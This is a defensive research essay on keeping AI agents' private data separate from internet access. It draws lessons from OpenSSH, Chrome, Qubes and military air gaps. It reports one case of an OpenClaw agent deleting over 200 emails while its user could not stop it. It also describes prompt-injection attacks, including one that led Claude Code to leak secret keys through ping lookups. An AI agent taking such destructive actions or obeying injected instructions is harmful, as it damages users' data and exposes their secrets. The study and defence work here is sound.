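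Researchers can now measure users' choices more closely. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) collected 9,200 entries from public projects' configuration files, each naming a connector that the project uses. The data show which connectors appear together, but the researchers leave the analysis of those combinations to others. That analysis would still miss private setups, and it would need repeated snapshots to show whether people start with separate setups and mix them later. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the drift from two modes to one is plausible, but its rate is unknown.

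### OpenClaw and mixing by choice

Most OpenClaw users started with a mixed setup rather than drifting into one. The assistant came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, by August 2026. People control it through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It appeals to them because it can act across their whole digital life, which usually means giving one agent access to their email, calendar, files and browser. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that a request to answer one email may give the agent access to the rest of the mailbox, the contact list and related files. Fortune (2026) quotes a simpler example, in which an agent that visits a restaurant's booking page also has access to a calendar full of personal information.

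In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. Users who valued what the agent could do by itself "kept widening" its reach. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Of the 44,767 posts that mentioned a result of using the agent, 42 percent were mainly about how well it did its tasks and 2 percent about exposure to risk.

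Some users did set limits. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, and another planned to use only local models for internal work. Ma and colleagues found that users set these limits at installation and reported doing useful work within them. People who post on Reddit are more enthusiastic than most, and a few of them can write many of the posts, so the percentages are a better measure of the discussion than of the users.

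OpenClaw's developers meant it to run on the user's device, but *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 copies that anyone on the internet could reach, including more than 15,000 that attackers could take over by known methods. Some owners had exposed their copies on purpose, while others had done so by misconfiguring them.

A mixed setup can do harm without an attacker. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount how OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from a Gmail inbox while a director of alignment at Meta watched. The director could not stop it by phone and had to get to the computer to end the process.

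Some evidence also favours OpenClaw. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and extract a secret it held. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with written rules against obeying emails. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison was impressed but would not rely on these defences where an injection could do irreversible damage. A user who sees 6,000 failures may reasonably decide that a partition isn't worth the trouble, and that decision will look right until an attack succeeds.

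### Why people abandon security rules

Long before AI agents, researchers studied employees who shared passwords or copied files where they shouldn't. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on how much of a burden compliance was and how they benefited from it. People accepted a certain amount of extra effort, their "budget", and complied less once they had reached that limit. *Comply or die is dead*, based on interviews with 126 employees, likewise found that people broke rules mainly because they thought the rules conflicted with productive work.

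A partition uses a lot of such a budget. The trip to Lisbon needed five transfers between modes or to an ordinary browser. At two minutes each, they would take the user ten minutes per trip, and the benefit is a prevented theft, which the user never hears about. The interviews suggest that the number of transfers matters more than how well the user understands prompt injection, but they aren't enough to predict how many transfers someone will tolerate.

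Hospital staff have worked around safety systems for similar reasons. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied barcode scanners meant to ensure that each patient gets the right drug. They identified 15 types of workaround, with causes that included smudged labels, damaged wristbands and flat batteries. Some nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes that they kept on doorframes or on their belts. The computer accepts a copy, but scanning it doesn't confirm who is in the bed. Similarly, a user who signs in to a mailbox inside a browser's AI profile loses the protection of a separate mode, although the profile still looks separate.

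The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance describes what can happen next in an organisation. People break a rule, nothing goes wrong, and breaking it becomes normal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, data had shown that seals eroded in the cold, but earlier flights had succeeded and managers kept explaining the warnings away. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Johann Rehberger argues that companies do something similar when they let unreliable model output trigger important actions, see that it usually goes well, and gradually drop their checks. He adds that temporary shortcuts become standard practice, especially when competitors are moving fast. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes an obvious economic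 loss.

The *Challenger* engineers could inspect worn seals after each flight, but users of agents have a harder task, because an agent that leaks a file may leave nothing for them to notice. They can see whether the agent does its work. In a user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were much less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. That is sensible if the mistake is a wrong calendar entry, but it also means that a capable agent will tend to collect permissions, however vulnerable it is to a hidden instruction.

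Rehberger writes about vendors and organisations, and he relies on examples rather than measurements. He also assumes that the dropped check was useful. If people catch only 5 percent of dangerous commands late in a session, replacing their approval with a classifier that catches more is an improvement. Reconnecting private data to the internet because the classifier has worked so far is closer to what Vaughan described.

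### Slowing the drift

Removing the override for single chats would eliminate the quickest way into a mixed setup. Users would have to open a new session in the other mode, leaving the private files in the old one. This would interrupt people in the middle of a task, and they might switch to a product without modes. A vendor can reduce that risk by letting users carry a short, visible piece of text, such as a search query, into the new session.

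Connectors that expire remove forgotten access without relying on users to remember it. If someone adds one connector a month and none expire, the agent has six after half a year. If each expires after 30 days, the agent has about one at a time. The 30 days should count from the last use. Otherwise, someone who uses a mailbox connector daily would get a monthly renewal prompt and learn to approve it without reading it. But a web connector used regularly alongside the mailbox would then never expire, so the software would also have to refuse to give one agent both private data and internet access.

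Administrators can do this for an organisation. Anthropic says that in Claude Code they can disable the bypass mode through managed settings, which users cannot override. A default that administrators have fixed also stays in place when Anthropic changes its own. This is the most reliable defence against individuals gradually loosening their settings, but it covers only the tools the administrator knows about. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project behind the assessment of 100 agents, told Help Net Security that coding and computer-use agents usually enter companies through individual staff and bypass procurement. People who use an agent at home are their own administrators and can reverse their settings at any time.

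Visible modes, such as Brave's differently coloured AI profile, help people who would otherwise mix private data and internet access by accident, but do little for someone who leaves the mode on purpose. A display would be more useful if it showed what the agent can currently reach, because a window labelled "private" may have gained a web connector since the user last checked. Someone from another team could also review the setup from time to time, since they may notice risks that its users have grown used to. *Normalization of deviance*, an essay on software companies, describes practices that seem ordinary to staff and appalling to outsiders.

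Convenience probably matters most. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to act securely when security is the default and the insecure choice takes more time or effort. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing permission checks entirely to avoid constant prompts. This account comes from Anthropic's announcement, which would be expected to feature satisfied customers, but it is what the compliance budget would predict.

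A partition should therefore make the separated route about as quick as the mixed one. The software could open the right mode along with the project, keep both agents ready, and let the user send a query from one to the other with a single click. The OpenClaw users studied by Ma and colleagues didn't much mind limits they had set beforehand or checking results afterwards, but they resented being interrupted during the work. So the software should rarely ask for approval, and when it does, it should show the complete text that is about to cross. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that people will read a request if it is uncommon and contains a real choice, although nobody has tested this at the boundary of a partition.

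Some tasks, like booking the Lisbon trip, will still be slower even with good design, because they need both private data and the internet. If the software offers no approved way to make a booking, users will build their own, most likely by adding a permanent connector. The software could instead open a temporary session that holds only the details for that booking, and delete it afterwards. This would break the strict rule for a few minutes, but the session would have no access to the mailbox.

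## What privilege separation in operating systems and browsers shows

Privilege separation means splitting a program so that the part exposed to attackers has few rights and the part with more rights is small. Programmers built this partition into web browsers, so people rely on it every day without noticing it and have almost nothing to maintain.

Privilege separation rests on the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user gets only the rights needed for the job. Least privilege is one of eight design principles for shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It limits the damage from a mistake, and if someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to check. Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. In every general-purpose system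 that testers had tried to break into, users could write programs that reached data they had no right to see.

Two other principles matter for partitions. "Least common mechanism" means sharing as little as possible, because any shared component may carry information between users, as Cline's package cache did between two jobs. "Fail-safe defaults" means refusing access unless a rule permits it, so that a mistake usually blocks access and somebody notices.

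### OpenSSH's monitor and child

OpenSSH's remote-login server must accept connections from strangers. At several points in a session, such as when it opens a terminal for the user, it also needs superuser rights, which give complete control of the computer. In the original design, the same process handled the connections and held these rights, so one bug could give a stranger control of the computer.

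*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how to split the OpenSSH server into processes with different privileges. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process, which handles everything that arrives from the network. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused user ID and can access only an empty folder in the file system. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request that begins with a length and a number for the type of request. The monitor has a list of the types it accepts at each stage, and it shuts down if it receives any other.

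| Stage | What the child may request | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Connection opens | Numbers for setting up encryption, and a signature to prove the server's identity | The numbers and the signature |
| Encryption is set up | A check of the user name | Valid or invalid |
| User name is checked | A check of a password or key | Success or failure |
| User is logged in | A terminal, or new encryption keys | An open terminal, or the numbers and signature for new keys |

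The child receives a signature but never the private key used to make it. An attacker who hijacks the child before login can have the monitor check a password, but anyone at the login prompt can already do that.

Privilege separation removed special rights from 67.7 percent of OpenSSH's code, counting the libraries it uses. The monitor had only 900 lines. If bugs were spread evenly, about two-thirds of them would no longer give an attacker superuser rights, though Provos and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They also examined five real flaws, including one in a compression library that no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Separation would have contained all five, some of which came to light only after the split was finished. But all five were in code that the child now runs, so they are not evidence about flaws in the monitor.

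The split changed only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000. Logging in and copying a 10-megabyte file took 2 to 14 milliseconds longer, which is less than the normal variation between runs. The slowdown was small because large amounts of data never pass between the monitor and the child.

A hijacked child process could still open connections to other computers on the local network. Provos and colleagues left that problem to other tools because they only wanted to protect the server's privileges, but a partition between agents also has to stop data from leaving.

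### Chrome's sandbox and Site Isolation

A browser's rendering engine turns a website's code into the page on the screen, so it routinely processes hostile input. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) described Chrome's original design when the browser launched. The engine runs in a sandbox that makes it hard for the engine to reach the user's files, and a separate browser process checks its requests. About 70 percent of the most serious flaws they found in browsers of the time were in the rendering engine.

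This design protected the computer from websites but did little to protect websites from each other. A page can embed parts of other pages, and Chrome often ran them all in one process. An attacker who hijacked that process could read a bank's page loaded in it. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains how Chrome then gave each site its own process. The browser process keeps a record of which site each process belongs to, and does not give it another site's passwords, cookies or stored data.

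Site Isolation began as a defence against bugs, but the discovery of the Spectre and Meltdown attacks made it urgent. These attacks exploit shortcuts in how processors work, and they can let a web page read anything in its own process even if the browser has no bugs. Browser makers first tried to make the attacks harder by giving pages less precise clocks and changing how the browser compiles their code. New variants kept appearing, and some of the compiler changes slowed programs by up to 15 percent. Site Isolation is designed to protect valuable data even if an attack succeeds, by keeping that data in other processes. Once it was on, Chrome restored the precise clocks and dropped the compiler changes.

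That choice resembles the one between trained resistance and a partition. Agents usually complete fewer tasks with a partition than with trained resistance, but in Chrome, separation gave web developers back features that the other defences had taken away.

It was expensive to build, though. The work took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Even searching for a word on a page needed new code, because the page's text was now spread over several processes. Users paid much less:

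| Measure | Effect of Site Isolation |
|---|---|
| Total memory, ordinary use | 9 to 13% more |
| Time until a page first shows content | At most 2.25% longer |
| The same, for quick moves back or forward | 28.3% longer (227 instead of 177 milliseconds) |
| Memory for one page with parts from many sites, in a laboratory test | Up to 89% more |

Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker read another site's documents. Site Isolation largely makes this type of bug harmless. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before Site Isolation launched and two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and the researchers expected attackers to exploit other weaknesses instead, for example by tricking the browser into putting two sites in one process.

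Chrome still has to let some data pass between sites, because websites routinely load images and scripts from each other, and 14 bugs let an attacker steal images or media this way. A filter keeps one site's private documents out of another site's process, but many websites label their files wrongly, so it blocks a file only when it can confirm the file's type. The filter blocks less than 1 percent of responses. Trusting the labels would have blocked 20 percent and broken many sites, which users would not have accepted. Chrome therefore lets a file through when its type is uncertain, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

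Chrome gave phones less protection because extra processes use memory that phones may not have. Computerworld's *Google strengthens Chrome site isolation* reported that Chrome on Android isolated only sites where users log in with a password, and only on devices with at least two gigabytes of memory. In 2025 Chrome was still experimenting with isolating every site on Android, according to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026).

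### The Rule of 2

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* also limits new code in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, to at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, a programming language that allows memory errors (such as C++), and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and notes its similarity to his lethal trifecta.

When a privileged part of the browser needs to handle a PNG image from a website, a sandboxed process can first decode the file into a plain grid of pixels. PNG is a complicated format, and its C decoder has had memory bugs. If a hostile image takes over the decoder, the privileged process still receives only a grid of pixels, which is simple enough to check. The attacker can choose what the picture shows, but could already do that by supplying an ordinary image.

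A browser developer can also comply by writing the code in a safer language, such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors. Meta's Rule of Two for agents has no such option. Nobody can yet build a model that is immune to prompt injection, so agent developers have to give up access instead.

Chromium does not always follow its own rule. On Windows, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++, reads untrusted data and has no sandbox by default. In early 2026 the team was still experimenting with one.

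### Flaws in the privileged part

Privilege separation does not help if the bug is in the part that keeps its privileges. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes such a bug in OpenSSH (CVE-2024-6387). If a client did not log in within 120 seconds, a timer interrupted the server, which then wrote to its log using functions that are unsafe to call in the middle of other work. By sending data at the right moment, an attacker could corrupt the server's memory and take over the computer without logging in. On a 32-bit Linux system, hitting that moment took about 10,000 attempts on average, or three to four hours. A full takeover took six to eight hours, because the attacker also had to guess a memory address and was right only half the time.

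OpenSSH had fixed the same bug in 2006, but in October 2020 a revision of the logging code accidentally removed the safeguard, and new versions were vulnerable until July 2024. Qualys nevertheless calls the bug "one slip-up in an otherwise near-flawless implementation". A partition for agents also has a privileged part, which includes the harness and the firewall, and an update to either could remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. Somebody should therefore repeat the tests after every update.

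OpenSSH's developers have responded to this kind of risk with more separation. The release that fixed the flaw also moved the code that listens for connections into its own program and removed the last support for turning off privilege separation (OpenSSH, 2024). Version 10.0 then moved the login code into its own program too. In *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8*, OpenSSH developer Miller (2024) wrote that the processes should eventually share very little code and inherit none of each other's memory.

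### Weak interfaces

An attacker who hijacks the child could also send the monitor malformed requests to try to trigger a bug. Provos and colleagues therefore kept the list of requests short and urged careful review of the code that reads them.

Many programs are written less carefully. For *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2023), Lefeuvre and colleagues built ConfFuzz, a tool that acts as a hijacked component and passes bad data across a boundary. They tested 25 popular applications at 36 places where a developer might divide them, and found 629 vulnerabilities. In one demonstration, they extracted secret keys from a supposedly isolated part of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Interfaces with more functions did not have more vulnerabilities, so keeping an interface small is not enough.

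Many of these boundaries had been ordinary calls between parts of a program that trusted each other, so the count shows the risk of dividing existing software and doesn't measure designs like OpenSSH's. Separating agents is often closer to dividing existing software, because someone who splits a working agent in two is likely to reuse connectors whose developers assumed that every request came from a trusted program.

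### Containing bugs or removing them

Daniel J. Bernstein divided his mail server, qmail, into several programs with separate user accounts, but he came to think that minimising privilege was a distraction. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he wrote that restricting a program's rights may limit the damage from some security holes but almost never fixes them. He argued that programmers should instead write fewer bugs, write less code, and reduce the amount of trusted code, by which he meant code that could violate the user's security if it went wrong.

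Bernstein accepted sandboxes where they make a program's bugs irrelevant to security, as when a confined decoder can do nothing except turn one person's file into one picture. He objected to taking away some of a program's rights while leaving it able to do serious harm. By that test, the user still has to trust an agent in internet mode to some extent. It has no secrets to leak, but it can invent a flight price that the user may act on.

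After years of sandboxing, the Chrome team concluded that the most efficient way to stay ahead of attackers was to prevent bugs at the source. The team had classified 912 serious security bugs and found that about 70 percent were memory errors. Chrome could not keep adding processes because they use too much memory, and the Rule of 2 was already stopping developers from shipping some features. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) repeated that sandboxing and Site Isolation were reaching their limits.

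Chrome has since done both. In 2026 its developers were rewriting in Rust the component that decides which process may have which site's data, and they had started work with Microsoft on a much stronger sandbox for the rendering engine on Windows. They were also receiving more bug reports because AI models had become good at finding vulnerabilities. Bernstein's advice suits the privileged side of an agent partition well, since that side is ordinary software that people and AI can check and repair. It is harder to apply to the model, which has no faulty line of code to correct, so containment is more valuable for agents than it was for mail servers.

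### Qubes OS

OpenSSH and Chrome provide little evidence about whether users can maintain a partition, because their users don't have to. Qubes OS, a desktop operating system first released in 2012, leaves that work to the user. It runs programs in separate virtual machines called qubes. A user might have one qube for work, one for banking, one for risky websites and an offline one for passwords. Each window has a coloured border that identifies its qube.

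Software enforces the separation between qubes, but the user decides what goes in each one. To copy text from one qube to another, the user copies it as usual, presses a key combination to move it to a shared clipboard, and then presses another in the destination qube. This makes accidental leaks unlikely. Qubes can also open a suspicious PDF in a disposable qube and convert it to plain images, much as Chromium does with a PNG. But if someone opens a stranger's attachment in the banking qube, the system can't detect the mistake.

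There is little evidence about how well people manage with Qubes OS, and most of it comes from enthusiasts who chose the system because they care about security. Some drawbacks are clear from the design. Running several virtual machines takes a lot of memory (the project recommends 16 gigabytes), some hardware doesn't work, and programs that depend on a graphics card run poorly. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary users put a file in the wrong qube, or whether they stop separating things after a few months.

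Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted some difficulty. Under their principle of "psychological acceptability", protection should be so easy to use that people apply it correctly by habit. They warned that people make errors when they have to translate what they want to protect into very different terms. A user who wants to keep a divorce private has to translate that goal into a technical decision, many times a day, about which qube a browser tab should be in.

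An expert can make Qubes easier to use by configuring its qubes in advance. The Freedom of the Press Foundation does this in SecureDrop Workstation, a Qubes-based system that news organisations use to read documents from anonymous sources. When a journalist opens a document, it automatically opens in a disposable qube without network access. This works because the journalists all do roughly the same task. An employer could configure agents in the same way for a task such as checking invoices, but a general assistant at home has no fixed task to prepare for.

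### What carries over to agents

OpenSSH and Chrome both put the checks in a different process from the one that reads hostile input. AI agents can be built the same way, but many are not. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files runs with the same rights as the code that processes input, which is roughly how OpenSSH worked before it adopted privilege separation.

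The comparison is weakest for the messages between the separated parts. OpenSSH's monitor identifies each request by an 8-bit number, which allows at most 256 types, and an attacker needs a bug in the monitor to make a request do anything else. If two language models exchange free text, the attacker doesn't need a bug, because a well-formed sentence can be the attack. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output. It also rules out using a model to clean up untrusted data, as the sandboxed decoder does for a PNG.

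Least privilege is also harder to define for an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an Android developer can choose an app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of tasks. An agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change halfway through. The paper also analysed eleven real attacks on agents and lists excessive privilege as a cause in six, and an uncontrolled flow of information in all eleven. In one attack, Claude Code needed approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which tests whether a computer is reachable. A hidden instruction made Claude Code leak secret keys by putting them in the address that ping looked up.

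Google is trying to have software set the boundary for each task. Its browsing agent in Chrome adapts Site Isolation by using "origin sets", which limit the agent to websites relevant to the task. As in Brave's browser, a second model that does not read the web page checks whether each action fits the user's goal, and can veto it if it does not. Users do not have to make the decisions that Qubes requires, but part of the protection depends on a model's judgement.

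The parts of an agent also keep changing, and its user can join the two sides by adding a connector. OpenSSH's developers decided once which code needed superuser rights, and even before 2024 nobody could turn the separation off without editing the source code. The long record of OpenSSH and Chrome is therefore good evidence that a partition can last when its developers maintain it and users have no reason to remove it, but weak evidence that one can last when users can rearrange it whenever it gets in their way.

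## What air gaps in military and industrial networks show

An air gap is the lack of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. It does not depend on software that an update might break, unlike the safeguard that OpenSSH lost in a revision. To cross it, someone has to plug in a cable or a modem, or carry the data by hand. Armies use air gaps mainly to prevent leaks of secrets, while operators of power stations and waterworks use them mainly to block malicious commands.

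An isolated computer still needs data from outside. A factory's control system needs security patches, new settings from its engineers and manuals for its operators, and managers want production figures from it. So people move files across almost every air gap, and attackers have used the same routes.

### Ways across the gap

The simplest route across an air gap is a removable drive, such as a USB stick. It can carry data in both directions, including files its owner doesn't know about. Another route is a maintenance laptop. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a 2013 study of the Stuxnet worm, explains that industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. A contractor may plug the same laptop into several clients' networks.

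A data diode is hardware that lets data through in only one direction. A typical one sends light down an optical fibre that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send anything back. Most network programs wait for the recipient to confirm each piece of data, but a diode blocks those confirmations. Each side therefore needs a program that acts as the other end of the connection, and the sender often transmits extra data in case some gets lost.

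The direction of a diode determines what it protects. A diode pointing into a secret network lets reports in and stops secrets from leaving, as the Bell–LaPadula model requires, but it can also let in a malicious file. A diode pointing out of a power station lets head office receive readings and stops it from sending commands, which protects the station's integrity but not the secrecy of the readings. An agent partition has to protect both secrecy and integrity, which no single diode does. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions amount to a two-way connection, so security depends on the checks applied to the data.

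A guarded transfer system, or guard, checks the data by accepting only certain kinds of message and comparing each one with fixed rules. A guard might pass a position report containing two coordinates and a time, and reject anything longer. It might convert a document to a simpler format, search it for secrecy markings and hold it until a person approves. Guards, like the restricted channels between agents, work far better on structured data such as coordinates than on prose.

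### How many gaps are real

In May 2011, Sean McGurk, a cybersecurity director at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the department had done hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies and had never found the network that ran the equipment separated from the company's business network. He said the department found 11 direct connections between the two networks on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

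If 200 randomly chosen companies had all failed this test, probably no more than about 1.5 percent of all companies would pass it. But the department's companies were not a random sample, and the figures don't show how many of them believed they had an air gap. Some of the connections may also have run through firewalls.

Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013) summarises a talk in which the engineer Eric Byres called the air gap a myth. He argued that vendors use it to excuse flaws in their products and managers use it to justify weak policies. Byres was chief technology officer of Tofino Security, which sold firewalls for industrial networks and stood to gain if customers gave up on air gaps. His criticism is still fair where a gap merely shifts traffic onto drives and laptops, because a company can monitor a network connection but may have no record of what people carry on those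 devices.

More recent evidence comes from internet scans for industrial equipment that anyone can reach. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 such systems. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a report by the security company Bitsight, describes its count for 2025 as flat. According to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026), the average was around 170,000 devices a month, and a projected rise to 200,000 did not happen. Earlier, the SANS Internet Storm Center reported an increase of about 30,000 over the three years after 2021. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* looked at four kinds of equipment that Iranian attackers had targeted or taken an interest in, and found that the equipment's exposure fell by 2.8 to 30.9 percent from June 2025 to March 2026.

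Some of these systems are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a census of roughly 150,000 exposed systems in which about one in five was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners probably mistake some decoys for real equipment and vice versa.

The scans count exposed equipment, but they can't show how many air gaps failed because nobody knows how many owners meant to isolate their equipment. Censys found about 70 percent of the exposed systems on consumer and mobile networks. Many owners or contractors had probably added a modem to reach the equipment remotely, much as a user adds a web connector to a private agent and forgets it. Such exposure can have serious consequences. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) recounts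 how attackers hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026. In the city of Braham, they briefly shut down the well and the treatment plant.

### agent.btz

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a program inside the military's secret network that was trying to contact an outside server. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the worm, agent.btz, had also infected the network for top-secret material. It spread by copying itself between computers and thumb drives. According to CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to transfer data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Other officials suspected a drive used at an internet café. Investigators collected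 thousands of drives but never identified the first infected one.

The worm was not sophisticated. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) notes that the security company Symantec had rated the worm's family as very low risk. Some people who fought it doubted Lynn's claim that a foreign intelligence agency had planted it. Even so, the clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, whose command helped to defend the networks, asked how many computers they contained and could not get an answer in over a month.

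Officials found no evidence that agent.btz had received instructions or delivered any secrets. The worm got in easily, but the classified networks had only very limited connections to the internet, so it had great difficulty sending anything out. A private-data agent that reads a hostile document should have the same difficulty.

The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 until February 2010. Officers in the field objected because many used the drives to download combat images and share reports. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the Pentagon had approved certain drives for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan but still prohibited personal ones.

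People with legitimate access found other ways to take data out. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied State Department cables from the secret network to a compact disk and gave them to WikiLeaks. The military then disabled writing to removable media on most of the network's terminals and installed software to report on the terminals that still allowed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). In 2013, The Washington Times reported that Edward Snowden had taken top-secret documents out on a USB drive, although the rules banned such drives from secret military networks. A security specialist told the newspaper that the NSA should have disabled the USB port.

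### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security companies discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Langner explains that someone had to install an early version on an engineer's computer or pass it on in an infected file. A later version could spread by itself through local networks and USB sticks. The attackers avoided the plant's network defences by infecting the computers of its contractors, who had weaker security and carried the worm inside on their laptops and drives. SecurityWeek cites a Dutch newspaper's report that a Dutch engineer brought Stuxnet in with a water pump.

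Symantec estimated in its 2011 dossier on Stuxnet that the worm may have taken five to ten core developers six months to build, not counting testers and managers. The attackers also needed the plant's designs, a copy of its control equipment to test on, and two stolen certificates that made their software look legitimate. Langner argues that realistic tests must have included working centrifuges filled with uranium gas. One press report put the cost at over a billion dollars, but Graham Cluley writes in *Stuxnet* that he finds this figure hard to take seriously without an explanation of how it was calculated.

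However, much of this expense had little to do with the air gap. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and the attackers needed the test centrifuges because they aimed to cause subtle physical damage. The air gap did force them to build everything needed for the sabotage into the worm beforehand, because the computers that programmed the controllers were unlikely to have internet access.

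They also could not control where the worm went. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers. Langner attributes the spread to contractors who carried it from Natanz to their other clients, some of which may have had air gaps of their own.

### ESET's 17 frameworks and GoldenJackal

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 publicly known malware frameworks that attackers had built for air-gapped networks over about 15 years. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. About half could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what to steal. Some attacks did not involve an internet-connected computer and probably relied on a person at the site. ESET attributes every framework to a well-resourced espionage group.

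In 2024, ESET described how one such group, GoldenJackal, had built two toolsets in five years. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and the other against a government organisation in an EU country between 2022 and 2024. In the embassy attack, malware waited on an internet-connected computer until someone plugged in a USB drive. The drive then carried programs to an isolated computer and brought back information about that computer. ESET believes that a user first had to open a disguised file, but after that, plugging in the drive was enough. The embassy's staff moved the drive back and forth for their ordinary work, which gave the attackers a slow two-way connection.

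The review's count stops in 2021. ESET found only parts of the embassy toolset and never recovered the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020), a catalogue last updated in October 2025, lists other groups and malware that have taken data out by USB, in some cases from air-gapped networks.

### Removable drives and laboratory channels

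Researchers, including Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University, have shown that malware can also send data out of an isolated computer through light, sound, heat or radio emissions. ESET found no confirmed use of such a channel in a real attack, although some people have claimed to see it happen.

Drives are a more practical threat than laboratory channels. A laboratory channel works only once malware is on the isolated computer, and a drive or laptop usually has to bring it there. The attacker then needs a receiver close enough to pick up the signal. At 1,000 bits per second, a 5-megabyte document would take about 11 hours to send, while a USB stick can hold thousands of them. A password would take less than a second, so these channels are more worrying for small secrets than for large files.

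ESET's definition of air-gap malware required an offline channel for communicating with the attacker, so it left out attackers who used a forgotten network connection and insiders who copied files. Judging by McGurk's figures, forgotten connections may be more common than infected drives in industry. A covert channel would leave no drive for investigators to examine, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems that attackers don't use such channels. It still makes sense to control drives and look for stray connections before paying to shield a room.

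### What air gaps cost attackers

Nobody can calculate a breach rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many air-gapped networks exist or how many attacks went unnoticed. Isolated computers do not send reports to security companies, and several of the 17 frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them. Undetected breaches make air gaps look safer than they are. Attackers who considered an air-gapped target and gave up also left no record, which makes air gaps look less useful than they are.

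The known cases suggest that air gaps keep out most attackers who want to steal data or control equipment remotely. Only 17 frameworks appeared in 15 years, and ordinary criminals built none of them. By contrast, the Minnesota attackers hit more than 30 water systems within days, probably over the internet or mobile networks.

An air gap mainly makes it harder for an attacker to send instructions to malware or retrieve what it has found. Getting the malware in is much easier. A low-risk worm crossed into the US military's secret networks, and no one has proved that anyone planned to put it there.

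### Designing the transfer path between agents

A partition between agents will probably be worse than an air gap at keeping attacks out. More than three-quarters of the attack frameworks ESET studied used malicious shortcut or autorun files, and Microsoft could patch the Windows flaws behind many such attacks, but no such patch exists for prompt injection. Stuxnet's developers also had to program every step in advance, whereas an injection can give an agent a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. The strictest controls should therefore be on the route out of the private side.

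An approved way to move data should also exist before anyone blocks the others. The Pentagon banned thumb drives more than a year before it approved replacements, and officers still needed to move images and reports in the meantime. Someone setting up a partition could first list what people send across in an ordinary week, such as search queries, price lists and contracts, and then provide a quick way to send each of them.

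Incoming and outgoing transfers should use separate routes, each with its own guard. The incoming guard can convert documents to plain text and mark them as untrusted. The incoming route should return nothing to the internet side, not even an error message from the private-data agent, which could contain a secret. The outgoing guard can apply the same format and length limits as a restricted channel between agents.

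Updates also need a controlled route into the private side. New versions of the harness, its connectors and its software packages come from outside suppliers, and they are trusted as much as the contractors' laptops were at Natanz. An administrator can test them on a separate machine that holds no private data, then copy over only the files that pass.

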